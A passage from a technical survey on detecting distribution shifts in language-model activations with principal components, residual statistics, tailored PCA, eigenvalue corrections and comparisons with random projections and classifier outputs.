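|---|---|---|---|
| Values shuffled | 26 | 6 | 3 |
| Features swapped | 32 | 1 | 2 |

On a soybean dataset with swapped features, the correlation strengthened from −0.58 to −0.87. The 2012 paper had found a similar but weaker pattern on 26 datasets, using the components that held the last 10% of the variance. When Kuncheva and Faithfull set a sixth of the features to zero, the minor components did significantly better on 12 datasets and worse on one. With a quarter set to zero, the minor components did better on 13 and worse on none.

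The one loss was on the Shuttle dataset, where the correlation weakened from −0.34 to −0.08. In the later paper, the minor components did far better on Shuttle than the original features when features were swapped, with a correlation of −0.45 against 0.25. The two papers used somewhat different setups, but the reversal suggests that the kind of fault matters at least as much as the data.

These results support monitoring a few minor components less strongly than they first appear to. The published comparisons are between minor components and the original features, and only the pilot experiment compared minor components with major ones. The later faults also favor minor components, because shuffling a feature's values destroys its correlations with other features while leaving its mean and variance unchanged. Correlated features nearly cancel in a minor component, so its scores spread out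 when the correlations disappear.

Kuncheva and Faithfull kept the components that held the last 5% of the variance, which were about 32 of the 36 components in a dataset of satellite images and 40 of the 60 in the sonar data. The experiments are therefore better evidence for dropping a few dominant components than for keeping only the very smallest.

Kuncheva and Faithfull set no alarm thresholds and assumed that observations were independent. They also suggest that some components with intermediate variance may be both important to the data and sensitive to change. For very high-dimensional data with a lot of redundancy, such as brain scans, they say a different choice of components may be necessary. A transformer layer is closer to that case than to a table with 20 features.

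### Monitoring all the discarded components together

An operator who keeps $k$ major components can monitor all the others with a single number. Let $s_j$ be the score along component $j$ after subtracting its reference mean, and let $\bar{x}$ be the mean activation vector in the reference data. The residual statistic is

$$Q = \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j^2 = \sum_{j=k+1}^{D} s_j^2.$$

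$Q$ is also called the reconstruction error, because it is the squared distance between the activation vector and the closest vector that can be built from the $k$ major components. The first expression for $Q$ takes little compute to evaluate. With ten major components, the monitor needs only ten scores and one squared length, so the operator doesn't have to compute the other 4,086 components.

Industrial statisticians have long combined this statistic with scores on the major components. Tveten cites control procedures for PCA residuals from 1979, and a review of novelty detection which found that the discarded part of the data is usually more useful for spotting outliers than the retained part.

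$Q$ adds up the squared scores without dividing them by their variances, so the discarded components with the largest variances dominate it. Suppose three discarded components have variances of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, and one observation moves by three standard deviations along the third. This adds only 0.09 to $Q$, which normally averages 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.72. Hotelling's $T^2$ divides each squared score by its variance, so the same movement adds 9 to $T^2$, which normally averages 3 with a standard deviation of 2.4. $T^2$ is far better at detecting this movement, but it needs accurate estimates of very small variances, whereas an error in estimating the variance of 0.01 hardly affects $Q$.

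A small, lasting shift in the mean is easier to detect if the operator averages the activation vectors in a window and computes $Q$ once for the average, rather than computing $Q$ for every vector and averaging the results. For a window of $N$ vectors, the first method has a signal-to-noise ratio higher by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, or about 7 when $N = 50$. For changes in spread or correlation, such as the shuffled features, the second method is better by the same factor. An operator can compute both from the same recorded data.

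### Major and minor components in two dimensions

Tveten's analysis starts from changes in the original variables and works out what each does to the components. He standardises the variables first, so the components come from the correlation matrix. If the data have mean $\mu_1$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_1$ after a change, the scores along component $v_j$ have mean $v_j^\top\mu_1$ and variance $v_j^\top\Sigma_1 v_j$. Before the change, their mean was 0 and their variance $\lambda_j$. The component's sensitivity is again the Hellinger distance between the two distributions, but now the spread can change as well as the mean. If the mean moves by $m$ and the standard deviation goes from $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ to $\sigma_{\text{new}}$, the squared distance for normal distributions is

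$$H^2 = 1 - e^{-m^2/(4\sigma_{\text{old}}^2+4\sigma_{\text{new}}^2)}\,\sqrt{\frac{2\,\sigma_{\text{old}}\,\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2+\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}}.$$

The square root depends on the change in spread, and the exponential depends mainly on the change in mean. Doubling a standard deviation gives the same distance as halving it.

Two unit-variance activations with a correlation of 0.8 have principal components with eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2. If the mean of one activation rises by 0.5, the mean score along each component moves by 0.35, which is 0.26 standard deviations for the major component and 0.79 for the minor one. With windows of 50 samples and a 1% false alarm rate, a monitor on the major component detects this shift 24% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a monitor on the minor component.

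If both activations rise by 0.5, the mean score along the minor component doesn't move. It moves by 0.53 standard deviations along the major component, which is enough for detection in 88% of windows. Tveten's formula gives these sensitivities for a wider range of changes:

| Change | Major component | Minor component |
|---|---|---|
| One mean rises by 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Both means rise by 0.5 | 0.18 | 0 |
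| One mean rises by 0.5, the other falls by 0.5 | 0 | 0.52 |
| One standard deviation doubles | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| One standard deviation halves | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Both standard deviations double | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| The correlation falls from 0.8 to 0 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

Tveten proves four propositions that extend these comparisons to other correlations and sizes of change.

**Changes in the mean.** The minor component is more sensitive if only one mean changes. If both change by the same amount, it is more sensitive when they move in opposite directions and less sensitive when they move together. For a positive correlation $\rho$ and shifts of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the general condition for the minor component to be more sensitive is

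$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 > \mu_1\mu_2\left(\frac{2}{\rho}-2\right).$$

Tveten's paper has $4/|\rho|$ where it should have $2/\rho$, but this algebra error doesn't affect the special cases. At a correlation of 0.8, the major component is more sensitive only if both means shift in the same direction and the smaller shift is more than half the larger. With a negative correlation, the major and minor components swap directions, so two means that rise together move the minor component instead.

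**Both variances change by the same factor.** The two components are equally sensitive, whatever the correlation.

When the variance of only one activation changes, the minor component is always more sensitive to an increase, and the major component is more sensitive to most decreases. Scores along the minor component are proportional to the difference between the two activations. When one activation varies less, it adds less variance to this difference but also cancels less of the other activation's variation. These effects nearly offset each other in the example, where halving one standard deviation raises the variance of the minor scores only from 0.2 to 0.225 but lowers the variance of the major scores from 1.8 to 1.025. The minor component is more sensitive to a decrease only if the correlation exceeds about 0.87 in absolute value and the decrease is large. At a correlation of 0.9, the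 standard deviation would have to fall below 49% of its old value.

**The correlation changes.** The minor component is more sensitive unless the correlation reverses its sign and becomes stronger than before.

A monitor can also miss a decrease in variance if it compares distributions with an unsuitable measure. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a popular measure of the difference between two distributions, depends on their order. If a standard deviation rises from 1 to 3, the divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 2.90. If it falls from 3 to 1, the divergence is only 0.65, although the distributions overlap equally in both cases.

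Qahtan, Wang and colleagues, in *A New Study of Two Divergence Metrics for Change Detection in Data Streams*, tested the consequences on single streams of simulated data. On a stream with 78 changes in standard deviation, a detector based on the ordinary divergence found 69% of the changes, one that took the larger of the two possible divergences found 72%, and one based on the area in which the two distributions don't overlap found 95%. None of the three raised a false alarm on this stream. An operator who monitors major components because they reveal decreases in variance should therefore use a symmetric measure, such as this area or the Hellinger distance.

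### Results in 20 and 100 dimensions

With more than two dimensions, the inequalities become too tedious to solve, so Tveten used simulations. He drew a thousand correlation matrices uniformly at random and applied a thousand random changes to each. Each change affected at least two dimensions. It shifted their means by a common amount of up to 3 standard deviations, multiplied their standard deviations by a common factor between 1/3 and 3, or weakened the correlations between them. He then calculated the sensitivity of every component.

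The minor components had the highest average sensitivity to changes in the mean, the variance and the correlation, in both 20 and 100 dimensions and regardless of how many dimensions changed. The journal version, *Which principal components are most sensitive in the change detection problem?* (2019), concludes that a few of the minor components are enough for detecting sparse changes. Tveten and Glad's method of choosing components by their sensitivity to sparse changes almost always selected minor ones.

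However, Tveten's percentiles show a wide spread around the averages. The most sensitive component depends heavily on the particular correlation matrix and change. An operator has one correlation matrix and cares about a limited set of shifts, so their best component may be quite different from the one that is best on average.

The random matrices also bias the simulation toward the minor components. In 100 dimensions, a correlation matrix drawn this way has typical correlations of only about 0.1. Its largest eigenvalue is close to 4, while its smallest is usually below 0.001. The standard deviation along the smallest component is therefore usually at most about 0.03, so a slight movement along it counts as a large change. The simulation uses the exact variances, whereas an operator has to estimate them.

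### What carries over to activations

Neither Kuncheva and Faithfull nor Tveten tested neural activations. The rule that each component contributes $m_j^2/\lambda_j$ to a shift in the mean is still a rough guide. The average advantage of the minor components may not hold for activations, because shifts in a network's inputs are unlikely to resemble the effects of broken sensors.

Many shifts change only how often familiar kinds of input occur. In the earlier example with English and German prompts, the difference between the two groups adds 4 to the variance of the scores, which may be enough to make that direction a major component. If all new prompts come from one group, the mean score moves by 0.89 standard deviations. That is 6.3 standard errors in a window of 50 prompts, so the monitor would almost certainly detect it. A monitor on a minor component could not detect this shift if the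 scores on that component have the same distribution in both groups.

Unfamiliar inputs may have the opposite effect. If two activations always rise together in ordinary text but not in computer code, the first code prompts will break the correlation and stand out along a minor component. An operator can check for either effect by running a few hundred shifted prompts through the model and calculating $m_j^2/\lambda_j$ for every component.

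Tveten's results for sparse changes may also not always apply to activations, because a failed sensor changes one variable, whereas a change of subject or language can alter many activations at once. If correlated activations move together as their correlation predicts, the major components are more sensitive, as when both means rise in the two-dimensional example. Even a shift concentrated in a few activations of one layer may spread across many in the next, because each layer mixes the outputs of the one before. The same shift could therefore be easier to detect in the minor components at one layer and in the major components at another.

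The eigenvalues of activations are also far more unequal than those in Tveten's simulations. His leading component in 100 dimensions has about 4 times the average variance. Delisle and Tan report that the leading component in Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first token, has 3% of the total variance, which is over 100 times the average in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. More unequal eigenvalues increase the advantage of minor components for blind changes, but they also mean that some minor components may reflect little more than rounding error. Many models store activations in bfloat16, where values between 8 and 16 come in steps of 0.0625. The rounding error of such a value has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a component that varies less than this may respond to a change in software or hardware unrelated to the inputs.

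Estimating the minor components is harder still. Suppose that all 4,096 dimensions were independent with a variance of 1, so that every direction varied equally. With 5,000 reference vectors, the estimated eigenvalues would range from about 0.009 to 3.6. New scores along the component with the smallest eigenvalue would still have a variance of 1, so dividing them by the estimated standard deviation would make them about ten times too large, and the monitor would constantly raise false alarms. With 100,000 vectors, the smallest eigenvalue would be about 0.64 and the scores only 25% too large.

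With too few reference vectors, some directions can have zero variance in the sample. Kuncheva and Faithfull's sonar data had 60 features, but their reference windows had only 50 examples, so at least 11 directions had zero variance in each window. Zero variance in such a small sample is no evidence that activations never vary along that direction.

Operators can correct the variances by recalculating them on reference data held out from the PCA. This removes most of the false alarms, but it doesn't make the directions more meaningful. If several components have nearly equal variances, a second reference sample may give quite different directions for them. The statistic $Q$ avoids this problem because it depends only on the subspace that the discarded components span. It is stable as long as a clear gap separates the last eigenvalue the operator keeps from the first one they discard.

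Non-normality matters most when scoring single observations. Rare large values, such as massive activations, can hide a shift in the typical score, and the formula for the Hellinger distance can then rank the components wrongly. An operator can instead estimate the distance from histograms of the scores. Averages over a window are closer to normal, unless the large values are so rare that most windows contain none.

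Operators who have no particular shift in mind can monitor both high-variance and low-variance components. *Sensitivity of principal components to system changes in the presence of non-stationarity* cites a method by Shyu and colleagues that combines the components with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, splitting the 1% false alarm rate equally between the two components detects the shift in one activation 99.7% of the time and the shift in both 82% of the time. Monitoring only the best component for each shift raises these rates to 99.9% and 88%, but requires knowing in advance which shift will occur.

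In a layer with thousands of dimensions, the corresponding choice is to monitor a few major components and use $Q$ for everything else, dividing the false alarm rate between them. Individual minor components are worth adding if their variances stay similar on new reference data, including data from each of the model's normal operating conditions, and if test shifts change their values.

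## Picking a subset by simulating the changes one expects

An operator who can describe the changes they expect can choose components by simulating those changes, instead of relying on a general rule about major and minor components. Tailored PCA, a method from Tveten and Glad, simulates thousands of possible changes, finds the component that each change affects most, and keeps the components found most often. They intended it for sensor networks, such as the 100 to 500 sensors on a ship, and tested it on simulated data and a simulated chemical plant rather than on neural activations.

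### How tailored PCA works

The operator standardises the reference data and computes the correlation matrix, its eigenvectors $v_j$ and its eigenvalues $\lambda_j$. The rest is a simulation:

1. Draw a hypothetical change at random, as a new mean $\mu_1$ and a new covariance matrix $\Sigma_1$.
2. Compute the sensitivity $H_j$ of every component to this change, using the Hellinger distance as before.
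3. Note which component has the highest sensitivity, and repeat from step 1 until there are $B$ simulated changes.
4. Compute each component's share of first places,
$$\hat{P}_j = \frac{1}{B}\,\#\{\text{changes for which } H_j \text{ is the largest}\}.$$
5. Keep the fewest components whose shares add up to at least a cutoff $c$.

In one run of the software on a random ten-dimensional correlation matrix, the component with the smallest variance came first in 63.8% of the simulated changes, and the next two components came first in 17.9% and 11.3%. These shares add up to 93%, so a cutoff of 0.9 keeps only these three components, while a cutoff of 0.99 keeps five.

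Tveten and Glad count how often each component is the most sensitive instead of averaging its sensitivities, because a component with a mediocre average may still be the best one for a particular kind of change. If the simulated changes are realistic, the chance that the monitor lacks the best component for the next change is at most $1-c$.

The count doesn't measure how large the sensitivities are. With a cutoff of 0.9, the chosen subset may leave out the most sensitive component for up to a tenth of the simulated changes. The shares don't show whether the chosen components would detect those changes almost as well or not at all. An operator can find out by listing the simulated changes to which no chosen component is sensitive.

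### The assumed changes decide the outcome

In Tveten and Glad's standard simulation, a third of the changes affect means, a third affect standard deviations and a third affect correlations. Each change affects a random set of variables, at most half of them. Means move by up to 1.5 standard deviations in either direction, standard deviations change by a factor between 0.4 and 2.5, and correlations shrink by a random factor. The source code in *change distributions* lets a user set the importance of each type of change, the number of variables affected, and the sizes and directions of the changes.

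These settings can reverse the result. Take two standardised activations with a correlation of 0.8, and suppose that only their means can change:

| Assumed shifts | Minor component most sensitive | Major component most sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| One mean shifts and the other stays the same | 100% | 0% |
| Both means shift independently, by up to 1.5 either way | 75% | 25% |
| Both means shift at random, with the same correlation of 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
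| Both means shift by the same amount | 0% | 100% |

If the means shift independently, a cutoff of 0.7 keeps only the minor component and a cutoff of 0.9 keeps both. If they always shift together, the method keeps only the major component at any cutoff.

Tveten and Glad tested whether their assumptions mattered by trying larger changes, smaller changes, and changes of equal size in all affected variables. They averaged the results across 1,000 random 100-dimensional correlation matrices. The results were very similar, except that the larger and smaller changes led to slightly more components being selected when the cutoff was close to 1.

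However, in all of these versions the affected variables are chosen at random, regardless of how they are correlated. The check therefore shows that the size of the changes matters little, but it does not show whether their pattern matters. For activations the pattern is the main uncertainty, because activations that rise together in ordinary use may also shift together when the inputs change.

### Using recorded shifts instead of simulated ones

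Tveten and Glad note that the method could in principle use any distribution of changes. An operator of a language model can replace the simulated changes with real ones by collecting a few hundred prompts for each kind of shift they care about, such as a new language, longer documents or more code. The operator then runs the prompts through the model and computes the mean and variance of the scores along each component. The Hellinger formula uses only these means and variances, so the operator doesn't have to estimate a full covariance matrix for every shift.

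One recording can also represent partial shifts. Suppose that the shifted prompts have mean score $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$ along a component, compared with 0 and $\lambda$ in the reference data. If a share $p$ of the inputs now consists of shifted prompts, the scores have mean $pm$ and variance

$$(1-p)\lambda + p\sigma^2 + p(1-p)m^2.$$

The operator can use this to check, without running the model again, whether the monitor would detect a new customer group that makes up 5% of traffic. Mixed scores are not normally distributed, so comparing histograms is safer for large shifts.

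Recorded shifts have some problems that simulated ones don't. With 300 prompts and 4,096 components, some component will appear to move by about 0.22 standard deviations by chance. The operator should therefore choose components on one half of the prompts and confirm them on the other half. Similar recordings also distort the count, since ten sets of code prompts would count ten times as much as one set of German prompts. Giving each kind of shift the same total weight solves this.

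With only five recorded shifts, the shares can only be multiples of 20%, so a cutoff means little. Requiring the chosen components to detect all five at an acceptable rate is more useful. The operator can check how well the choice works for unexpected shifts by leaving out one kind of shift when choosing the components, then testing them on it.

### How tailored PCA performed in simulations

Tveten and Glad compared tailored PCA with monitoring the major components, the minor components, or the raw variables. They used 100-dimensional normally distributed data and 30 random correlation matrices, half with high correlations and half with low ones. Each monitor had 200 reference observations and a false alarm probability of 1% over 100 steps. The changes began as soon as monitoring started and affected 2% to 98% of the variables.

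All the monitors looked for a change in the mean or variance of each stream at any of up to 200 recent time points, then combined the evidence across streams. On the raw variables, the test also used a guess at the share of affected variables. It treated the variables as independent, so it could not detect a change in their correlations. These are the average detection delays in steps, with every method at its best setting:

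| Correlations | What changed | Major components | Minor components | Tailored PCA | Raw variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mean | 27.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 15.2 |
| High | Variance | 198.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| High | Correlation | 50.2 | 10.8 | 22.4 | not detectable |
| Low | Mean | 20.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 16.0 |
| Low | Variance | 184.3 | 158.8 | 154.8 | 8.3 |
| Low | Correlation | 30.0 | 28.5 | 52.3 | not detectable |

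The test needs at least two observations after a change, and Tveten and Glad describe the fastest delays as 2 to 3 steps. The averages below 2 therefore probably come from a slightly different way of counting.

When the variables were highly correlated, the two smallest components were enough to almost immediately detect a shift of half a standard deviation in only 2% of the variables. The main exception was a change in the correlations among very few variables, which took 100 to 300 steps to detect. In a smaller test with 500 dimensions, the minor components detected changes in very few variables almost as quickly as in 100 dimensions.

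This advantage disappeared when correlations were low. The components' variances are then closer together, so a shift stands out less along the minor ones. Tailored PCA took about as long to detect mean shifts as monitoring the raw variables did, and it took about 155 steps to detect changes in variance, compared with 8.3 on the raw variables.

A change in the variance of one variable is hard to detect in a component that mixes many variables. If 100 uncorrelated variables contribute equally to a component and the standard deviation of one variable halves, the variance of the component falls by less than 1%. Tveten and Glad found that the minor components were worst at detecting decreases in variance and that the major components were more sensitive to them. This agrees with Tveten's results in two dimensions.

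The comparison favours tailored PCA in one respect, because Tveten and Glad supplied it with the type of change to expect (mean, variance or correlation). They also chose the best setting for every method after the test, so all the delays look shorter than an operator could expect. The raw-variable test ignored correlations and no monitor used all 100 components, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from dropping components and how much from taking correlations into account.

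Tailored PCA detected changes no faster than taking the minor components, since it chose roughly the same ones. But its performance depended less on a number set by hand. For mean shifts with low correlations, five of the six cutoffs tested came within one step of the method's best average delay. Of the six numbers of minor components tested, only the largest, 20, did.

This advantage did not extend to decreases in variance or changes in correlation when the correlations were low. For changes in correlation, even a cutoff of 0.999 kept too few components. In the chemical-plant test, however, using a version of tailored PCA for autocorrelated data detected changes clearly faster than using the minor components.

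An operator with no particular changes in mind therefore gains little by using tailored PCA instead of a reasonable number of minor components. Tailoring should help more when the expected shifts follow the correlations in the data, but these simulations did not include that case.

### How many directions to keep

Tveten and Glad advise setting the cutoff too high rather than too low. Leaving out a necessary component can make a change very hard to detect, while a few unnecessary ones only slow detection slightly. The same trade-off appears in the earlier example of a window test with a 1% false alarm rate and a shift with noncentrality 20. Suppose that the shift is spread equally over four components, and that the operator adds these four first:

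| Components monitored | Noncentrality they carry | Chance of an alarm per window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 37% |
| 2 | 10 | 62% |
| 4 | 20 | 88% |
| 10 | 20 | 75% |
| 100 | 20 | 17% |

Monitoring six components too many loses 13 percentage points, while monitoring two too few loses 26. But the loss keeps growing as more components are added, so the advice to err on the high side applies to a few extra components, not hundreds.

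Tveten and Glad suggest reducing the data to roughly 7–10% of its dimensions, or about 290 to 410 components in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. A sum over 300 components would detect the shift in the example in only about 6% of windows. The best number depends on how many components the expected shifts move, and there is no reason for it to grow in proportion to the width of the layer. In the simulations with 100 dimensions, the best number varied from 2 to 20 depending on the correlations.

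A more direct way to choose the number of components is to calculate the chance of an alarm for each expected shift as components are added, keeping the total false alarm rate fixed. The average chance rises as long as new components carry enough of the shifts and falls when they mostly add noise. The operator should also check the shift with the lowest chance of detection, since the monitor may almost never detect it even when the average is good.

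### Close eigenvalues make the directions unstable

So far the components have been treated as known, but the operator has to estimate them from the reference data. With a large number $n$ of independent, normally distributed observations and distinct eigenvalues, the estimated eigenvector $\hat{v}_j$ is approximately normally distributed around the true one, with covariance matrix

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l\neq j} w_{jl}\,v_l v_l^\top, \qquad w_{jl} = \frac{\lambda_j\lambda_l}{(\lambda_j-\lambda_l)^2}.$$

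Tveten and Glad's paper has $v_j v_j^\top$ in place of $v_l v_l^\top$. This must be a misprint, because an eigenvector has length one, so a small error can only tilt it towards the other eigenvectors. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) also notes that the covariance matrix is singular in the direction of $v_j$ itself.

The squared difference $(\lambda_j-\lambda_l)^2$ in the denominator means that two components with similar variances are hard to tell apart. For a component with a variance of 0.10, the formula gives these typical tilts towards a neighbouring component:

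| Variance of the neighbour | 200 observations | 5,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.3° | 0.5° |
| 0.20 | 5.7° | 1.1° |
| 0.11 | too large for the formula | 8.5° |

In the last row, 200 observations give almost no information about where the two components lie within the plane they span. *Quantifying the Estimation Error of Principal Components* (2017) gives a bound that doesn't rely on the large-sample approximation. The sine of the angle between the estimated and true components is at most twice the operator norm of the error in the covariance matrix, divided by the gap to the nearest eigenvalue. Once this norm exceeds half the gap, the bound is above 1 and allows any angle.

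Major components are often easier to estimate because their eigenvalues tend to be further apart. In *How close are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the sample and actual covariance matrices?*, Loukas (2017) used a dataset of 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1, each with 784 pixels, and found that far fewer than 784 images were enough to estimate the first and fourth components. Loukas also proves a bound on the probability of confusing two components. The bound decreases as the number of samples or the squared difference between the two eigenvalues increases.

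Confusing two components with nearly equal variances does little harm if the operator monitors both, because rotating them within their plane hardly changes the sum of their squared standardised scores. It can do harm if the operator keeps only one, because part of a shift may fall on the other. Tailored PCA can separate such components in this way, since each may rank first in some of the simulations and a small difference in the count may decide which ones pass the cutoff. The operator should keep or drop them as a group.

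To check for instability, the operator can split the reference data in half, choose $k$ components from each half, and compute

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(\hat{v}_i^\top\hat{w}_j\big)^2,$$

where $\hat{v}_i$ and $\hat{w}_j$ are the components from the two halves. The result is 1 if both sets span the same subspace. For two unrelated sets of ten directions in 4,096 dimensions, it would be about 0.002. A low value means that the choice depends heavily on which reference data the operator happened to record.

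### Small eigenvalues are underestimated

The last principal component is the direction with the lowest variance in the reference sample. With many dimensions and few observations, some direction will have low variance by chance, and PCA will find it. New data don't have the same chance pattern, so the variance of their scores along that direction is higher than its eigenvalue.

The earlier example with 4,096 independent dimensions of variance 1 is an extreme case. For uncorrelated data like these, with $D$ dimensions and a large number $n$ of observations, the estimated eigenvalues range from about $(1-\sqrt{D/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{D/n})^2$. With 100 dimensions and 200 observations, as in Tveten and Glad's simulations, the smallest eigenvalue is near 0.09 and the largest near 2.9. Scores from new observations along the smallest component would have about 12 times the estimated variance.

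*Sparsistent filtering of comovement networks from high-dimensional data* (2021) shows the same pattern for simulated data, with a wider spread when there are more dimensions per observation. The following table gives the consequences for a monitor that tests single scores along the smallest component at a nominal false alarm rate of 1%:

| Dimensions per observation | Smallest estimated variance (true value 1) | Variance of fresh scores divided by estimate | Actual false alarm rate |
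|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 12 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 380 | 89% |

Correlated data have the same problem. *On the overestimation of the largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix* (2017) proves that if enough of the true eigenvalues lie close to the smallest one, the probability of underestimating the smallest approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

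A clear gap between the smallest eigenvalue and the others reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Finding the smallest component is then much like regressing one variable on the other 99. With 200 observations, that regression overfits the reference data, so scores on new data have about 4 times the estimated variance. This raises a nominal 1% false alarm rate to about 19%.

The error also affects which components tailored PCA chooses, because the method treats the estimated correlation matrix as exact. Suppose a shift moves the mean score along the smallest component by 0.3. With the estimated variance of 0.09, the component appears to have a sensitivity of about 0.35, but with the true variance of 1, its sensitivity is 0.11. Tailored PCA therefore tends to favour components whose estimated variances are too low by chance.

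Tveten and Glad prevented the extra false alarms by setting the threshold with a bootstrap that re-estimates the components in each repetition. This raises the threshold, which probably contributes to the long delays when correlations are low. The bootstrap doesn't correct the choice of components, because every repetition uses the ones already chosen.

### Correcting the estimated variances

The simplest remedy is still to recalculate the variances on held-out reference data. With 1,000 independent observations, the typical error of each variance is about 4.5% for normally distributed scores, whatever the number of dimensions. If the operator also uses tailored PCA, they should keep the original eigenvectors but use the correlation matrix of the held-out data to compute sensitivities. In the uncorrelated example, the held-out variance of the smallest component would be close to 1, which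 would show that it isn't a low-variance direction.

Operators with too little data to split can use shrinkage, which moves the estimated eigenvalues closer together and leaves the eigenvectors as they are. For standardised data, linear shrinkage replaces each estimate $\hat{\lambda}_j$ with

$$(1-a)\hat{\lambda}_j + a,$$

where $a$ lies between 0 and 1. *Eigenvectors of some large sample covariance matrix ensembles* (2009) credits Ledoit and Wolf with finding the best linear formula. Linear shrinkage can be too strong for a component whose true variance is very small. With $a = 0.05$, an accurately estimated variance of 0.001 becomes 0.051, and a shift along that component looks seven times smaller in standard deviations.

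Nonlinear shrinkage avoids this by correcting each eigenvalue by a different amount. *Spectrum Estimation* (2014) explains that the optimal formula gives the variances of the estimated components, which differ from the true eigenvalues. Each estimated component is a mixture of several true ones, so its variance is a weighted average of theirs. A monitor needs this average to standardise new scores.

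A cruder option is an eigenvalue floor, which replaces every variance below some minimum with that minimum. The shrinkage rules in *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model* (2013) have a floor of 1 because they assume that all but a few of the true eigenvalues equal 1. That assumption is unlikely to hold for activations, where a floor of 1 would remove most of the advantage of the minor components. An operator can instead set the floor at the point in the spectrum below which held-out variances are much larger than the estimated ones. The floor should also be above the variance caused by rounding.

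None of these corrections stabilises the directions. If the components differ between two halves of the reference data, the operator still has to either collect more independent observations or monitor the unstable components as a group.

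## Directions found by means other than principal components

Principal components depend only on how the reference activations vary, not on what the network does with them, so a component's variance is not a reliable measure of how strongly it affects the model's answers. An operator can also get directions from the model's weights, from labelled examples or from a second network trained on the activations, or pick them at random, which takes the least computation.

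### Random projections

To use random projections, the operator draws a few random vectors, scales each to length one and monitors the scores along them. The reference data only supply the means and variances. Suppose that a shift moves the mean activation vector by $m$. Along a random direction in $D$ dimensions, the squared movement averages $\lVert m\rVert^2/D$. The variance of the scores averages $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/D$, where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of all $D$ activations. In units of variance, the squared movement is therefore roughly

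$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

In a layer with 4,096 standardised activations, the denominator is 4,096. If every activation rises by half a standard deviation, the ratio is 0.25, and a window of 50 observations has a noncentrality of about 12.5 along a typical random direction. If a single activation rises by two standard deviations, the ratio is 0.001 and the noncentrality is 0.05, far too small for the test to detect the shift. Random projections also tend to miss shifts along minor components, because almost every random direction picks up some of the much larger variation along the major ones.

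### Autoencoders and classifier outputs

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared random projections with other ways of reducing an image to a few numbers in *Failing Loudly* (2018). They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their principal components, random projections and autoencoders each reduced an image's raw pixels, rather than activations, to 32 numbers. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. They tested a trained one and one with random weights.

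They also used the ten output probabilities of an image classifier, its predicted class alone, and a "domain classifier" that they trained to tell new images from reference images. The simulated shifts included noise, rotations, adversarial changes and the removal of images from one class, and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They tested each number separately with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and corrected for the number of tests, aiming for a total false alarm rate of 5%. The predicted class and the domain classifier needed other tests. These are the average detection rates by number of new images:

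| What they tested | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Major principal components | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projections | 15% | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Trained autoencoder | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted class | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
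| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The output probabilities did best at every sample size. The principal components beat the raw pixels with ten images but did worse with 10,000. A large sample probably makes up for the noise of many separate tests, but it can't restore the information the projection discarded. Rabanser and colleagues kept only the major components, so these results aren't evidence against the minor ones.

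The ranking also depends on the test. With a kernel test that compares all dimensions of the representation jointly, the untrained autoencoder did best, detecting 43% of shifts with 100 images and 61% with 1,000, compared with 35% and 50% for the output probabilities. Training the autoencoder didn't improve on this. An autoencoder with only linear layers would learn the same subspace as the major principal components, so anything a nonlinear autoencoder adds comes from its nonlinear layers, which don't give the operator fixed directions to monitor.

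Separate tests on the output probabilities for 1,000 images detected 97% of the strongest rotations, translations and zooms, but only 40% of the shifts that removed images from one class. They detected the weakest noise 10% of the time, and using 10,000 images didn't improve that rate.

The domain classifier did poorly with few images, partly because half of them are used to train it. It is more useful for describing a shift. When the tests unexpectedly found a difference between MNIST's own training and test sets, many of the images the domain classifier picked out were sixes. Rabanser and colleagues then found that the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. An operator who trains a linear domain classifier on activations can also keep its weight vector as a direction to monitor.

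### Later comparisons of outputs and activations

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, compared output probabilities with the activations just before them on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The shifts included noise, rotation, zoom, adversarial changes and two sets of unusual natural images. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a shifted window gets a higher alarm score than an unshifted one, so that guessing would give 50%. These are the results for the classifier ResNet50 by window size:

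| Recorded numbers and test | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities, separate tests | 61% | 87% | 89% | 100% |
| Activations, separate tests | 72% | 81% | 75% | 86% |
| Output probabilities, kernel test | 54% | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| Activations, kernel test | 75% | 87% | 83% | 83% |

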